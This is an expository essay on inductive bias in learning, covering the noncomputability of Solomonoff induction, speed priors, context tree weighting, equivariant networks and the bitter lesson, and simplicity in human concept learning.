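Suppose a predictor p is computable and gives its probabilities as exact fractions. We can then write a program that prints a binary sequence D one symbol at a time. At each step, the program runs p on the symbols printed so far and prints the symbol to which p assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. D is therefore computable, but p never gives its next symbol a probability above 1/2, so p doesn't learn D. It loses at least one bit per symbol, while a predictor that contains D's program loses nothing, so p's regret grows without limit.

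Laplace's rule for the urn is a simple case. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for each symbol, so D begins with 0. The rule then gives another 0 a probability of 2/3, so D continues with 1. The counts are now level and the cycle repeats, which makes D the alternating sequence 010101…

We could repair the rule by mixing it equally with "repeat 01". The mixture learns the alternating sequence but has its own diagonal sequence. It gives 0 a probability of 3/4 as the first symbol, so its diagonal sequence begins with 1, and the full sequence is 10 followed by 01 forever. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding many such sequences to a mixture makes it much slower and still leaves another one out.

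Generating the diagonal sequence D also takes little more computation than running p. The predictor that always predicts the opposite of p takes about as long to run as p does, so a rival with a copy of p's code could generate D.

### How Levin's prior escapes

A mixture of all computable sources learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it can't be computable. Levin's larger class, the semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below, avoids this contradiction.

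An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) to a total for each one that finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing. Putnam's construction fails against M because it requires identifying the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability, and programs that are still running may raise a total that is currently low. Levin's class can therefore contain a member, M, that dominates every other member.

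*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that M is not computable. If M were computable, a program of some length, say 100 bits, would output its diagonal sequence. By dominance, M's probability for any initial segment of that sequence would then be at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But each symbol of a diagonal sequence at least halves the probability, so after 101 symbols it would be at most 2⁻¹⁰¹, which contradicts the bound.

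Predictions are harder to approximate than M. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As a search finds more programs, its estimates of M(x1) and M(x) can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after an hour the programs found so far have a total weight of 0.009 for continuing with 1 and 0.001 for continuing with 0. The estimated probability of 1 is 90%. If the next day's search finds programs with a total weight of 0.02 that continue with 0, the estimate drops to 30%. The estimates converge to the right value, which makes the prediction limit-computable, but no algorithm can determine when they are close.

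Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that M's predictions can't be approximated from below. Suppose they could. A program could then search for a number of 1s after which the approximation puts M's probability of another 1 above 1/2. The program prints that many 1s, then a 0, and starts a new search. Each search succeeds, because M would learn any sequence that continued with 1s forever. The whole sequence is therefore computable, yet M assigns the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the theorem that M learns every computable sequence.

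Solomonoff's normalised version of M is also limit-computable. M's missing probability comes from programs that stop printing. Leike and Hutter show that removing these programs gives a mixture that, on some reference machines, isn't even limit-computable.

### Having to predict today

Leike and Hutter compare limit computation to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it. The answer is close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is.

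A forecaster must stop the search at some point to make a prediction. Sterkenburg observes that the stopping points either follow a computable rule or they don't. Suppose the rule is to search for n² steps before predicting symbol n. The search and the rule together form a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction produces a sequence that it never learns. A computable rule that allows more steps fails in the same way on a different sequence. If no computable rule describes the stopping points, then no computer can carry out the method.

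Allowing limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods doesn't help either. Putnam's argument works again at that level, so no limit-computable predictor learns every limit-computable sequence.

### A gold standard to approximate

Solomonoff accepted that nobody could run his predictor. In 1997 he wrote that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and Hutter has defended the same view. Leike and Hutter add that an ideal is useless unless ordinary computers can approximate it, so it must at least be limit-computable, a condition that M meets. Ebtekar and colleagues call universal induction a formal optimum for a learner with unlimited computation. They suggest that AI systems can aim for its regret bound, at least against rivals that use far less computing time, and that researchers can use universal induction as a baseline for studying how real systems differ.

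Sterkenburg replies that the ideal gives almost no guidance. Its distinctive merit is that it learns every computable sequence, which no computable approximation can do. The theory also doesn't indicate which approximations work better in the short term, and Neth showed that two of them can disagree forever. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible in the prior, which doesn't require the mathematics.

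He seems right that the ideal doesn't determine what a designer should build, but a limited form of the regret bound still holds. Suppose a predictor mixes all self-delimiting programs of up to 30 bits and runs each for a fixed time per symbol. There are at most about a billion of them, and the mixture's total loss never exceeds that of any of them by more than 30 bits. A computer could run this predictor, and more computing time would extend the guarantee to more programs. But each extra bit of length can double the number of programs. The designer must also decide whether to use the time on longer programs or on slower ones, and M can't guide that choice because it ignores running time.

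### Levin's exchange rate between length and time

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that counts both:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x, and the minimum is over all programs that print x. Doubling a program's running time adds as much to the total as making the program one bit longer.

Suppose two programs print the same data. One is 20 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, so its Kt score is 20 + 40 = 60. The other is 45 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps, so its score is 45 + 10 = 55. M weights programs by length alone, so the 20-bit program gets 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times the weight of the other. Kt favors the 45-bit program because its score is lower. At a billion steps per second, the 45-bit program finishes in about a microsecond, while the 20-bit program takes about 18 minutes.

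The logarithm comes from the time it takes to search for a program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a search in phases. Phase i runs every program of up to i bits and gives a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. The 45-bit program gets the 2¹⁰ steps it needs in phase 55, and the 20-bit program gets its 2⁴⁰ steps in phase 60. In general, x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up. A search can therefore find Kt, unlike K, but the first 55 phases take about 4 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 120 years at a billion steps per second.

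### Speed priors

A speed prior penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that a machine generates our data deterministically and that this machine, like any other, has limited resources. He therefore postulates that the outputs no program can print within t steps have a total prior probability at most proportional to 1/t.

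He defines the prior with a coin-tossing procedure. A universal machine starts with a budget of one step. Whenever it exceeds its budget, a coin toss either doubles the budget or ends the run. Whenever it needs another bit of program, a toss supplies the bit and the budget halves. The prior probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x.

Each bit of a program halves its weight twice, once for getting the right bit and once for the extra doubling needed to restore the budget. Each doubling of running time halves the weight again. A program of ℓ bits that takes t steps therefore has a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. Filan and colleagues derive this formula and propose a variant that follows Kt directly, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/t.

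The two priors rank the programs in the example differently. The variant gives the fast 45-bit program 32 times the weight of the slow 20-bit one. Schmidhuber's prior gives the slow program a weight of about 2⁻⁸⁰ and the fast one about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it favours the slow program by a factor of about a million, because it counts length twice as well as penalising time.

Both priors can be computed to any chosen accuracy. Filan and colleagues worked out how much computation they require and how good their predictions are. In the table below, a task takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of n, such as n². Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, and doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, these examples give 100, 1,024 and a number with 309 digits.

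| | Universal prior M | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Filan and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program with ℓ bits and t steps | 2^(−ℓ) | about 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2^(−ℓ)/t |
| Time to compute for n symbols | not computable | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time if the data come from a polynomial-time program | not computable | polynomial | exponential |
| Errors on such data | limited forever | grow like log n | grow like log n |
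| Extra errors on random sources computable in polynomial time | at most of order √n | no useful bound known | at most of order √(n log n) |

The variant takes more computation because many long, fast programs could together have substantial weight. After k phases of the search, the weight still missing from Schmidhuber's prior is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For the variant, the known limit is about 2/k, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes far more phases.

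Neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time in general, and the proof reuses Putnam's argument. If a polynomial-time algorithm could approximate either prior well, the diagonal sequence built against that algorithm would also take only polynomial time to compute. The prior would then make few errors on that sequence, but the algorithm does badly at every step by construction, so it can't be a good approximation. Filan and colleagues remark that M and the speed priors each succeed on a certain class of sequences and therefore can't belong to that class.

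In 1989, Vladimir Vovk found a predictor that runs in polynomial time. But its designer must choose a limit on the sources' running time in advance, a choice the speed priors don't require, and the predictor may fail on sources that exceed the limit.

### What speed priors learn badly

The main weakness of speed priors is with sources that take a long time to compute. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n² steps to print n symbols. Under the variant prior, its weight after a million symbols is about 2⁻²⁰/2⁴⁰, so the predictor makes at most about 60 errors. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the limit becomes 20 + n errors, which guarantees nothing because n predictions can't produce more than n errors. M would make at most 20 errors on either sequence. Unless the slow sequence also has a faster description, a speed prior treats it much like a series of coin tosses.

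Schmidhuber's prior may also have trouble with truly random sources. A program that prints a particular record of n coin tosses generally needs about n bits, and the prior counts them twice. The proof that works for the variant then bounds the loss at about 2n bits, whereas a predictor that knew the coin was fair would lose n. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists but left the question open. Schmidhuber's assumption that the world is deterministic avoids the problem, since apparent randomness would then come from some program.

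The argument depends heavily on that assumption. A learner with little time has a practical reason to skip slow programs, because it can't run them. But the learner's limits don't show that the data came from a fast program, since whatever produced the data may have had far more time.

### Learning in a world with limited computation

A learner sometimes doesn't need to predict the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees T data points one at a time and guesses a label of 0 or 1 for each. The points can depend on each other in any way, as long as some program can generate them within a known polynomial time limit. The labels follow a fixed rule from a class with finite VC dimension.

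A single algorithm provably learns the labels under every such process, without the process being specified in advance. Its number of errors grows more slowly than T, at a rate that depends on the VC dimension and on the length of the shortest fast program for the process. The algorithm draws samples from a universal simulator, which in a certain sense dominates every process within the time limit. It also needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class that fits given labels, and its running time grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

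The simulator can produce typical data, but using it to continue the data seen so far is hard if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. The learner can therefore predict the labels without being able to predict the next data point, so the result doesn't provide a fast version of Solomonoff induction.

### Structure that a bounded learner can find

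One-way functions also show that a string can have low Kt and still be infeasible to predict, because Kt counts the time to run a program but not the time to find it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose a generator 1,000 bits long turns a 256-bit seed into a million symbols in 2³⁰ steps. The output's Kt is at most about 1,286, so it is very simple by that measure. But a learner that doesn't know the seed can't predict the next symbol noticeably better than chance in any feasible time.

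Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define learnable structure so that it depends on the learner's computing time. They consider all programs that can both generate data and calculate probabilities for it within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

program length + expected log loss on the data

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner limited to T steps can extract. The expected log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to that learner. A repeating pattern has little of either. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of a pseudorandom generator's output for any polynomial-time learner.

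Finzi and colleagues illustrate the idea with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a new value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, and each takes only eight bits to specify. They applied three of the rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

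With rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models' loss quickly fell to its lowest level. With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the models made no progress. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity partly from the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is large when a model keeps learning for a long time. Rule 54 had high epiplexity, and the other two had little.

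M would hardly distinguish the three rules, since their programs are almost equally short. A learner that can't simulate a process step by step may need a longer model that describes the patterns the process produces. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, such a learner could memorise the kinds of objects that appear and how they move, although none of these objects are in the rules. The best model for a learner with limited computation can therefore be longer than the program that generated the data.

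A short program could predict every final row in the rule 30 experiment exactly, with far less computation than a language model, because applying the rule 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates. By the formal definition, the final row would then have almost no entropy given the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rule 30 is unpredictable for every learner with the same computing time. The measured entropy reflects what these networks learned in training, which depends on their inductive bias as well as their computing time.

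## Built-in structure and the trade between generality and data

Engineers set part of a learner's inductive bias by building in assumptions about the data, and the effects of those assumptions can be measured in bits. A true assumption reduces the amount of data the learner needs because it leaves less to find out, but a false one may prevent the learner from ever predicting well, however much data it gets.

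### The break-even point

The regret bound says that a mixture loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than a source of weight w. A narrow class has few members, so each can have a large weight. With eight equally weighted hypotheses, for example, the mixture loses at most 3 bits more than the best one. But if the true source isn't among them, even the best hypothesis keeps losing a little on every symbol compared with the true source.

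Suppose that loss averages 0.05 bits per symbol. A universal predictor does include the true source, but with a weight of only 2⁻²⁰⁰, so it loses 200 bits finding it and then predicts correctly. After n symbols, the extra losses are

narrow class: 3 + 0.05n bits

universal predictor: 200 bits

The two losses are equal when 0.05n = 197, which gives n = 3,940. Until then, the narrow class has the smaller loss. After a million symbols, it has lost about 50,000 bits, while the universal predictor has still lost only 200.

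The break-even point depends on how wrong the narrow class is. If it loses 0.001 bits per symbol, the universal predictor needs 197,000 symbols to catch up. If the narrow class contains the true source, the universal predictor never catches up, but its deficit stays at 197 bits, or about 0.0002 bits per symbol over a million symbols. The total loss from a false assumption therefore grows without limit, unlike the fixed loss from leaving out a true one.

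A learner can also combine the two predictors in an equal mixture, which never loses more than one bit beyond the better of them. Switching between them can do better. Suppose the universal predictor loses all its 200 bits in the first 1,000 symbols. A learner that used the narrow class until then and the universal predictor afterwards would lose only 53 bits. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes a mixture over all possible switching schedules. By its bound, not knowing the right schedule adds at most 26 bits over 4,000 symbols, for a total of at most 79. An ordinary mixture switches much later because it weights each predictor by its whole record, including the universal predictor's early mistakes.

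### Context tree weighting

No program can compute the universal predictor in this example, but some narrower mixtures are easy to compute. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced a mixture of trees, each of which specifies which recent symbols determine the probability of the next one. In the paper's example, if the last symbol was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.1. If the last symbol was 0, the tree also looks at the symbol before it, and the probability of a 1 is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00.

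Each tree has a short code, with a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each place where the tree stops before the maximum depth. With a maximum depth of three, the example takes 5 bits, so its prior weight is 2⁻⁵. Rathmanner and Hutter treat this code length as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

Each leaf, or end point, of a tree gets its probabilities from its own count of the symbols that followed its context. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives a 1 the probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), a formula closely related to Laplace's rule.

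Averaging over the trees one by one would be hopeless. There are 26 trees of depth three or less, 677 of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less. The algorithm avoids this by calculating one number for each context, starting with the longest contexts:

P(context) = ½ × (probability from the context's own counts) + ½ × P(context with an earlier 0) × P(context with an earlier 1)

At the maximum depth, the calculation uses only the counts. Multiplying out the full formula gives one term for each tree, weighted by that tree's prior probability. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the final result is the data's exact probability under the mixture of all the trees. Each new symbol changes only the contexts that match the recent past, so with a maximum depth of five, each symbol requires six updates instead of a separate update for each of 458,330 trees.

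For the sequence 01010101, preceded by a 1, a maximum depth of one allows two trees, each with weight 1/2. The first doesn't use earlier symbols and gives these eight symbols a probability of about 0.0011. The second uses the previous symbol and gives them about 0.075, which is 70 times as much. For the next symbol, the first tree gives 0 a probability of 0.5, the second gives it 0.9, and the mixture gives it 0.894.

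Willems and his co-authors also bound the regret. Over 3,000 symbols in their three-leaf example, the mixture loses at most 5 bits because the tree is unknown and about 18 because the three probabilities are unknown. The second part grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so the regret keeps rising slowly even when the class contains the true source.

The method does badly on patterns that don't suit trees. Suppose the data start with 30 coin tosses, and each later symbol copies the one 30 places earlier with probability 0.9. A tree of depth 24 can't distinguish this from more coin tosses, so it loses 0.53 bits per symbol forever. A universal predictor that loses 200 bits while finding the rule would overtake it within about 400 symbols. Raising the maximum depth to 30 brings the rule into the class, but hardly helps. A program can express the rule in one line, but the tree has to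 branch on all the symbols in between, which gives it more than a billion leaves that each need their own data.

### What convolution and symmetry assume

Neural networks have built-in structure too. A convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, slides a small filter across the image and uses the same parameters (adjustable numbers) at every position. A 3 × 3 filter needs only nine parameters, while a layer that connects every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to every point of an equally large output needs 100 million.

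The design of a convolutional network assumes that the search for useful features can start in small neighbourhoods of pixels, and that a feature looks the same wherever it appears. If so, a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it everywhere, without separate examples for each position.

Networks that predict the properties of molecules often rely on other symmetries. A file can list ten atoms in 3.6 million different orders, and the molecule's energy is the same in all of them. A network that adds up a contribution from each atom has this permutation symmetry automatically. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy either, but the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant under rotation if rotating its input always rotates its output in the same way:

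f(g·x) = g·f(x), for every rotation g and every input x

The puzzle of the nineteen numbers shows how much data a symmetry can save. Suppose a learner assumes that adding any amount to the input adds the same amount to the output. This leaves only 19 of the 19¹⁹ possible functions, those of the form x + b, so observing that 4 maps to 4 is enough to predict that 0 maps to 0. But if the true function is the cubic g, 0 maps to 9, and once the learner observes this, none of the functions it considers fits the data.

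### Experiments with and without the structure

In 2021, researchers at Google published the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much like the words of a sentence. It has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million images it did better. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with weaker built-in structure have since largely replaced convolutional networks.

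Rotational symmetry has held up better. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Both learned to predict the motion of simulated solid objects as they fell and collided. At every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary one. According to the paper's fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss.

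The equivariant network's lead was wider with less data. Training the ordinary network on randomly moved and rotated copies of the examples (data augmentation) closed that gap after thousands of passes through the data. Augmentation made no difference when the network saw each example only once.

The advantage in computation may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel most of a 13-fold reduction. Their "ordinary" network also had some built-in structure, since it ignored the order of its inputs. Both networks had to move each object as a rigid whole, and this constraint improved the results substantially.

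In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the benefit of symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. Ten times the computation reduced error by about 28% in the network without rotational symmetry and by about 60% in the network with the most detailed equivariant features. The ranking was the same when they measured training time instead of operations.

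However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap. The researchers chose a basic design for the network without symmetry because larger plain transformers trained unstably. Using finer directional features in the most symmetric network also made its error fall faster, and this comparison is more convincing because it stays within one design.

Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer-based network on the same kind of task in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* and got a different result. They added two optional encodings of angles and distances, then measured how much worse the network did without them.

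| Parameters | Training examples | Change in energy error without the encodings | Change in force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

The encodings became almost unnecessary only when both the network and the dataset were large. Extra data did little to make up for their absence in the smaller network. Removing them also made the larger network more than three times as fast, which could easily justify a 3% increase in force error.

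This doesn't contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, because Qu and colleagues tested helpful information rather than a constraint, and none of the networks in the table enforces rotational symmetry. *Zatom-1* (2026) offers a more direct comparison between its transformer for molecules and an equivariant version of it. The equivariant version learned faster and scored higher on validation data.

Other recent work favours learning the symmetry. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move towards data augmentation, which is simpler and needs less compute. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, report that networks without the constraint can learn rotational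 symmetry very accurately through data augmentation. The distance beyond which atoms no longer affect each other may not need to be built in either. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025), a plain transformer learned a cutoff that matched the one in hand-designed networks.

These experiments suggest that building in exact symmetries still reduces the data and theoretical computation needed at the scales tested so far. Whether it saves time or money depends on how efficiently the equivariant network runs.

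### When a correct symmetry excludes the truth

A network can respect a true symmetry and still be unable to represent the right answer. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with patterns that vary with direction, and patterns of higher angular order vary more finely. In a simple implementation, doubling the maximum order can multiply the computation by 64, so engineers usually stop at a low order.

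Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, tested the effect on MACE, a widely used equivariant network. They fitted versions of it to one arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. The target included patterns up to order six. A version whose features stopped at a lower order could build some finer patterns by multiplying its features together, but on new arrangements its predictions for these were often no better than always predicting zero. It couldn't build the finest patterns at all, so it couldn't fit them even on the arrangement it had trained on.

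Their own network has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns it from rotated examples. It matched or beat published reference models on several molecular properties and ran faster. Its predictions were only approximately symmetric, but this made little difference for most of the physical quantities they checked. In the break-even calculation, a low-compute version of a true assumption can therefore have the same effect as a false one, leaving an error that more data won't remove.

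### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A soft preference gives some hypotheses a small positive weight that data can raise, while a hard constraint gives them zero weight, which stays at zero whatever the data.

In the puzzle of the nineteen numbers, a learner could put half its weight on the 19 functions x + b and half on all polynomials of degree three or less. After the three observations, it gives the answer 0 a probability of 99.7%, almost as high as under the hard constraint. If 0 turns out to map to 9 instead, the learner can still fit the data with the cubic g. If the symmetry does hold, its total log loss is at most one bit higher than under the hard constraint.

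Real networks combine built-in and learned structure. Qu and colleagues enforce permutation symmetry and the conservation of energy, provide angles and distances as optional information, and leave rotational symmetry to be learned. They impose only the constraints that are hard for a network to learn precisely. This seems sensible for conservation of energy, since the designers have no reason to want a network that can violate it.

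Soft preferences can require a lot of computation even when they require little data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried adding a penalty for breaking rotational symmetry, calculated from five rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took about six times as much computation, and the error fell no faster with added computation than it did without the penalty. Training still had to search among asymmetric functions, which an equivariant design excludes.

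### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He cites the program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by relying on massive search, and a similar outcome in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton says that researchers keep adding built-in knowledge because it always helps at first, but that progress later levels off.

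The break-even calculation shows why this pattern should be common. Human accounts of how to play chess or recognise speech are rarely exactly right. A researcher who tests an idea on 1,000 symbols will not notice an error of 0.05 bits per symbol, and will conclude that the built-in knowledge works. If budgets keep growing, someone will eventually run the experiment on a million symbols, where the same error is large enough to decide the result.

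The argument depends on having enough data as well as computation. In chess and Go, a program can generate its own data by playing against itself, so faster computers also produce more data. A hospital with 300 recorded cases of a rare disease can't do this, and for decades it may have too few cases for a general method to match one with built-in structure.

The argument also requires the built-in knowledge to be at least slightly wrong. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes a reply, the "Bittersweet Lesson", that the symmetries and conservation laws of physics are truths about the world rather than rules of thumb. Building in exact structure adds no loss per symbol, so more data alone never lets a general learner overtake a model that has it. This may explain why convolution lost its lead as datasets grew, while rotational symmetry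 kept its own in Brehmer and colleagues' simulations. Photographs only roughly satisfy convolution's assumptions, since the sky is usually at the top, but the laws of motion are the same in every direction.

Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, although he notes that modern vision networks retain convolution and certain invariances. His advice seems too broad when a symmetry is exact and takes little computation to enforce, but his point about computation still applies when enforcing the symmetry is slow, as the results of Abbott and colleagues show.

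### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They think human intelligence only seems general because people don't notice the tasks they are bad at. For example, even the best human chess players are weak compared with ordinary chess software. Their main argument is that a system that divides limited resources among many tasks has less for each, and that the share falls to zero with infinitely many tasks. They add that training on several tasks can make a network worse at each of them, and cite AlphaFold as an example of what focus can achieve.

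They accept the bitter lesson because they distinguish specialising in a subject from building in knowledge of it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structure, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this description well, since it dropped built-in symmetry but remained specialised.

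The argument about limited resources is weak when the resource is data. A mixture that gives 1,000 subjects equal weight needs only about 10 extra bits to find the right one. If the weights shrink as they do in the universal prior, the mixture can even cover infinitely many subjects and need only a finite number of extra bits for each. Each subject can keep a positive share of the weight even though the average share falls to zero.

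The argument is stronger for computation. Running all those hypotheses takes computation, and a network has a fixed number of parameters for everything it learns. With equal computing budgets, a specialized system should usually outperform a general one on its task, unless the general system learns something useful for that task from its other tasks. But budgets are rarely equal, and a general system can attract far more investment because it has more uses.

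Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for a single system that sends each task to a specialised part of itself. Many general-purpose models already work this way. This makes the thesis hard to test, because the success of such a model would also count as evidence for specialisation.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that the brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. They reply that with realistic limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because a learner can give every computable pattern some weight and still need far more data than it will ever see to find most of them.

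"Superhuman adaptable intelligence", a proposed replacement for AGI, measures a system by how quickly it learns useful new tasks. This is close to measuring how much weight the system's prior gives to useful tasks.

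## Priors drawn from the study of human learning

A child can learn a new word, a card game or the shape of a letter from a few examples, so people's inductive bias must already favour many of the things they need to learn. Engineers could copy that bias if psychologists could identify it. People may share the universal prior's preference for simplicity.

### Short formulas and easy concepts

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measured how hard people find it to learn different kinds of rules. He invented species of amoeba that differed in the size, shape, shading and number of their nuclei. Participants saw every possible amoeba on one screen, sorted into members and non-members of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which were members.

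Feldman used a concept's Boolean complexity to predict how hard it is to learn. This complexity is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest rule for the concept that uses only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

Across 41 kinds of rule, accuracy fell as complexity rose. People were also more accurate when the objects that fit the rule were the smaller group on the screen. Complexity can't explain this second effect, because a rule and its opposite are equally complex. Together, the two factors accounted for about half the variation in accuracy.

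Six of the 41 concepts had puzzled psychologists since 1961, when Roger Shepard and two colleagues ranked them by difficulty. Each of the six uses three features and has four of the eight possible amoebas as members.

| Type | Example of a rule | Feldman's count | Shortest possible | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Large | 1 | 1 | easiest |
| II | Large and dark, or small and light | 4 | 4 | second |
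| III | Dark and large, or light and round | 6 | 4 | about equal third |
| IV | At least two of large, dark and round | 6 | 5 | about equal third |
| V | Large, except that dark round ones must be small | 6 | 6 | about equal third |
| VI | An even number of large, dark and round | 10 | 10 | hardest |

Feldman's counts fit the human order less closely than they first seemed to. His original counts match it exactly, but he shortened the formulas with approximate methods that missed shorter versions of two of the six. The correct counts are equal for types II and III, although people find type II easier.

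The counts also depend on the language, as every measure of length does. If "an even number of" were a basic term, type VI would need only three mentions, fewer than type III, yet people find type VI the hardest. For human learners, the choice of reference machine is partly an empirical question, because psychologists can look for the basic terms that best fit people's mistakes. The answer would describe people without showing that their language suits the world.

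A more basic limit of the experiment as evidence about priors is that participants saw every amoeba, correctly sorted, before the test, so they never had to generalise to an unseen case. The results show that people retain simple rules more easily but leave open whether they also guess simple rules when several fit, though the two are probably related. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) made that connection explicit with a Bayesian learner whose prior favours rules that a small grammar can build in few steps.

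### The simplicity principle

In *The logic of human learning* (2000), Nick Chater called Feldman's result important but asked how far it extends beyond such concepts. In *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), Fass and Feldman found that description length also accounted well for how people learn two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones.

Chater and Paul Vitányi went much further in 2003, proposing that in perception, language learning and categorisation the mind looks for the shortest description of its input, with Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal measure. For example, people see an X as two straight lines that cross, although it could equally be two bent lines that touch at their corners.

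No brain can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but Chater and Vitányi reply that everyday problems are often simple enough for rough approximations to work. A harder objection, also raised against Occam's razor, is that the simplicity principle can fit any result until someone specifies the code used to measure simplicity. Feldman specified a code, so his results could have contradicted his hypothesis.

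In a rival account, people store examples and judge new cases by their similarity to old ones, without forming a rule. According to a later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of concept learning at the time worked this way.

### Objects, numbers, agents and causes

A preference for short formulas doesn't determine which objects and properties the formulas describe. Feldman's participants already saw each amoeba as a separate object with a size and a shape, whereas a camera outputs only a grid of brightness values.

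The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a few systems of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, number and geometry. In her account, infants expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and affect each other only on contact. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod sliding back and forth behind a block until they lost interest, then removed the block to show either one long rod or two short ones. The infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had assumed a single rod and found the two pieces new. Other experiments suggest that infants under a year old keep track of small numbers of things, expect people to have a goal when they reach, and notice when one object sets another moving.

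Babies can learn a lot in four months, so such results don't prove that the knowledge is inborn. Newborns fail the rod test, and babies begin to pass easier versions at around two months. But newly hatched chicks pass a similar test with almost no visual experience. A brain can evidently start with some knowledge of objects, though it is less clear how much human brains start with.

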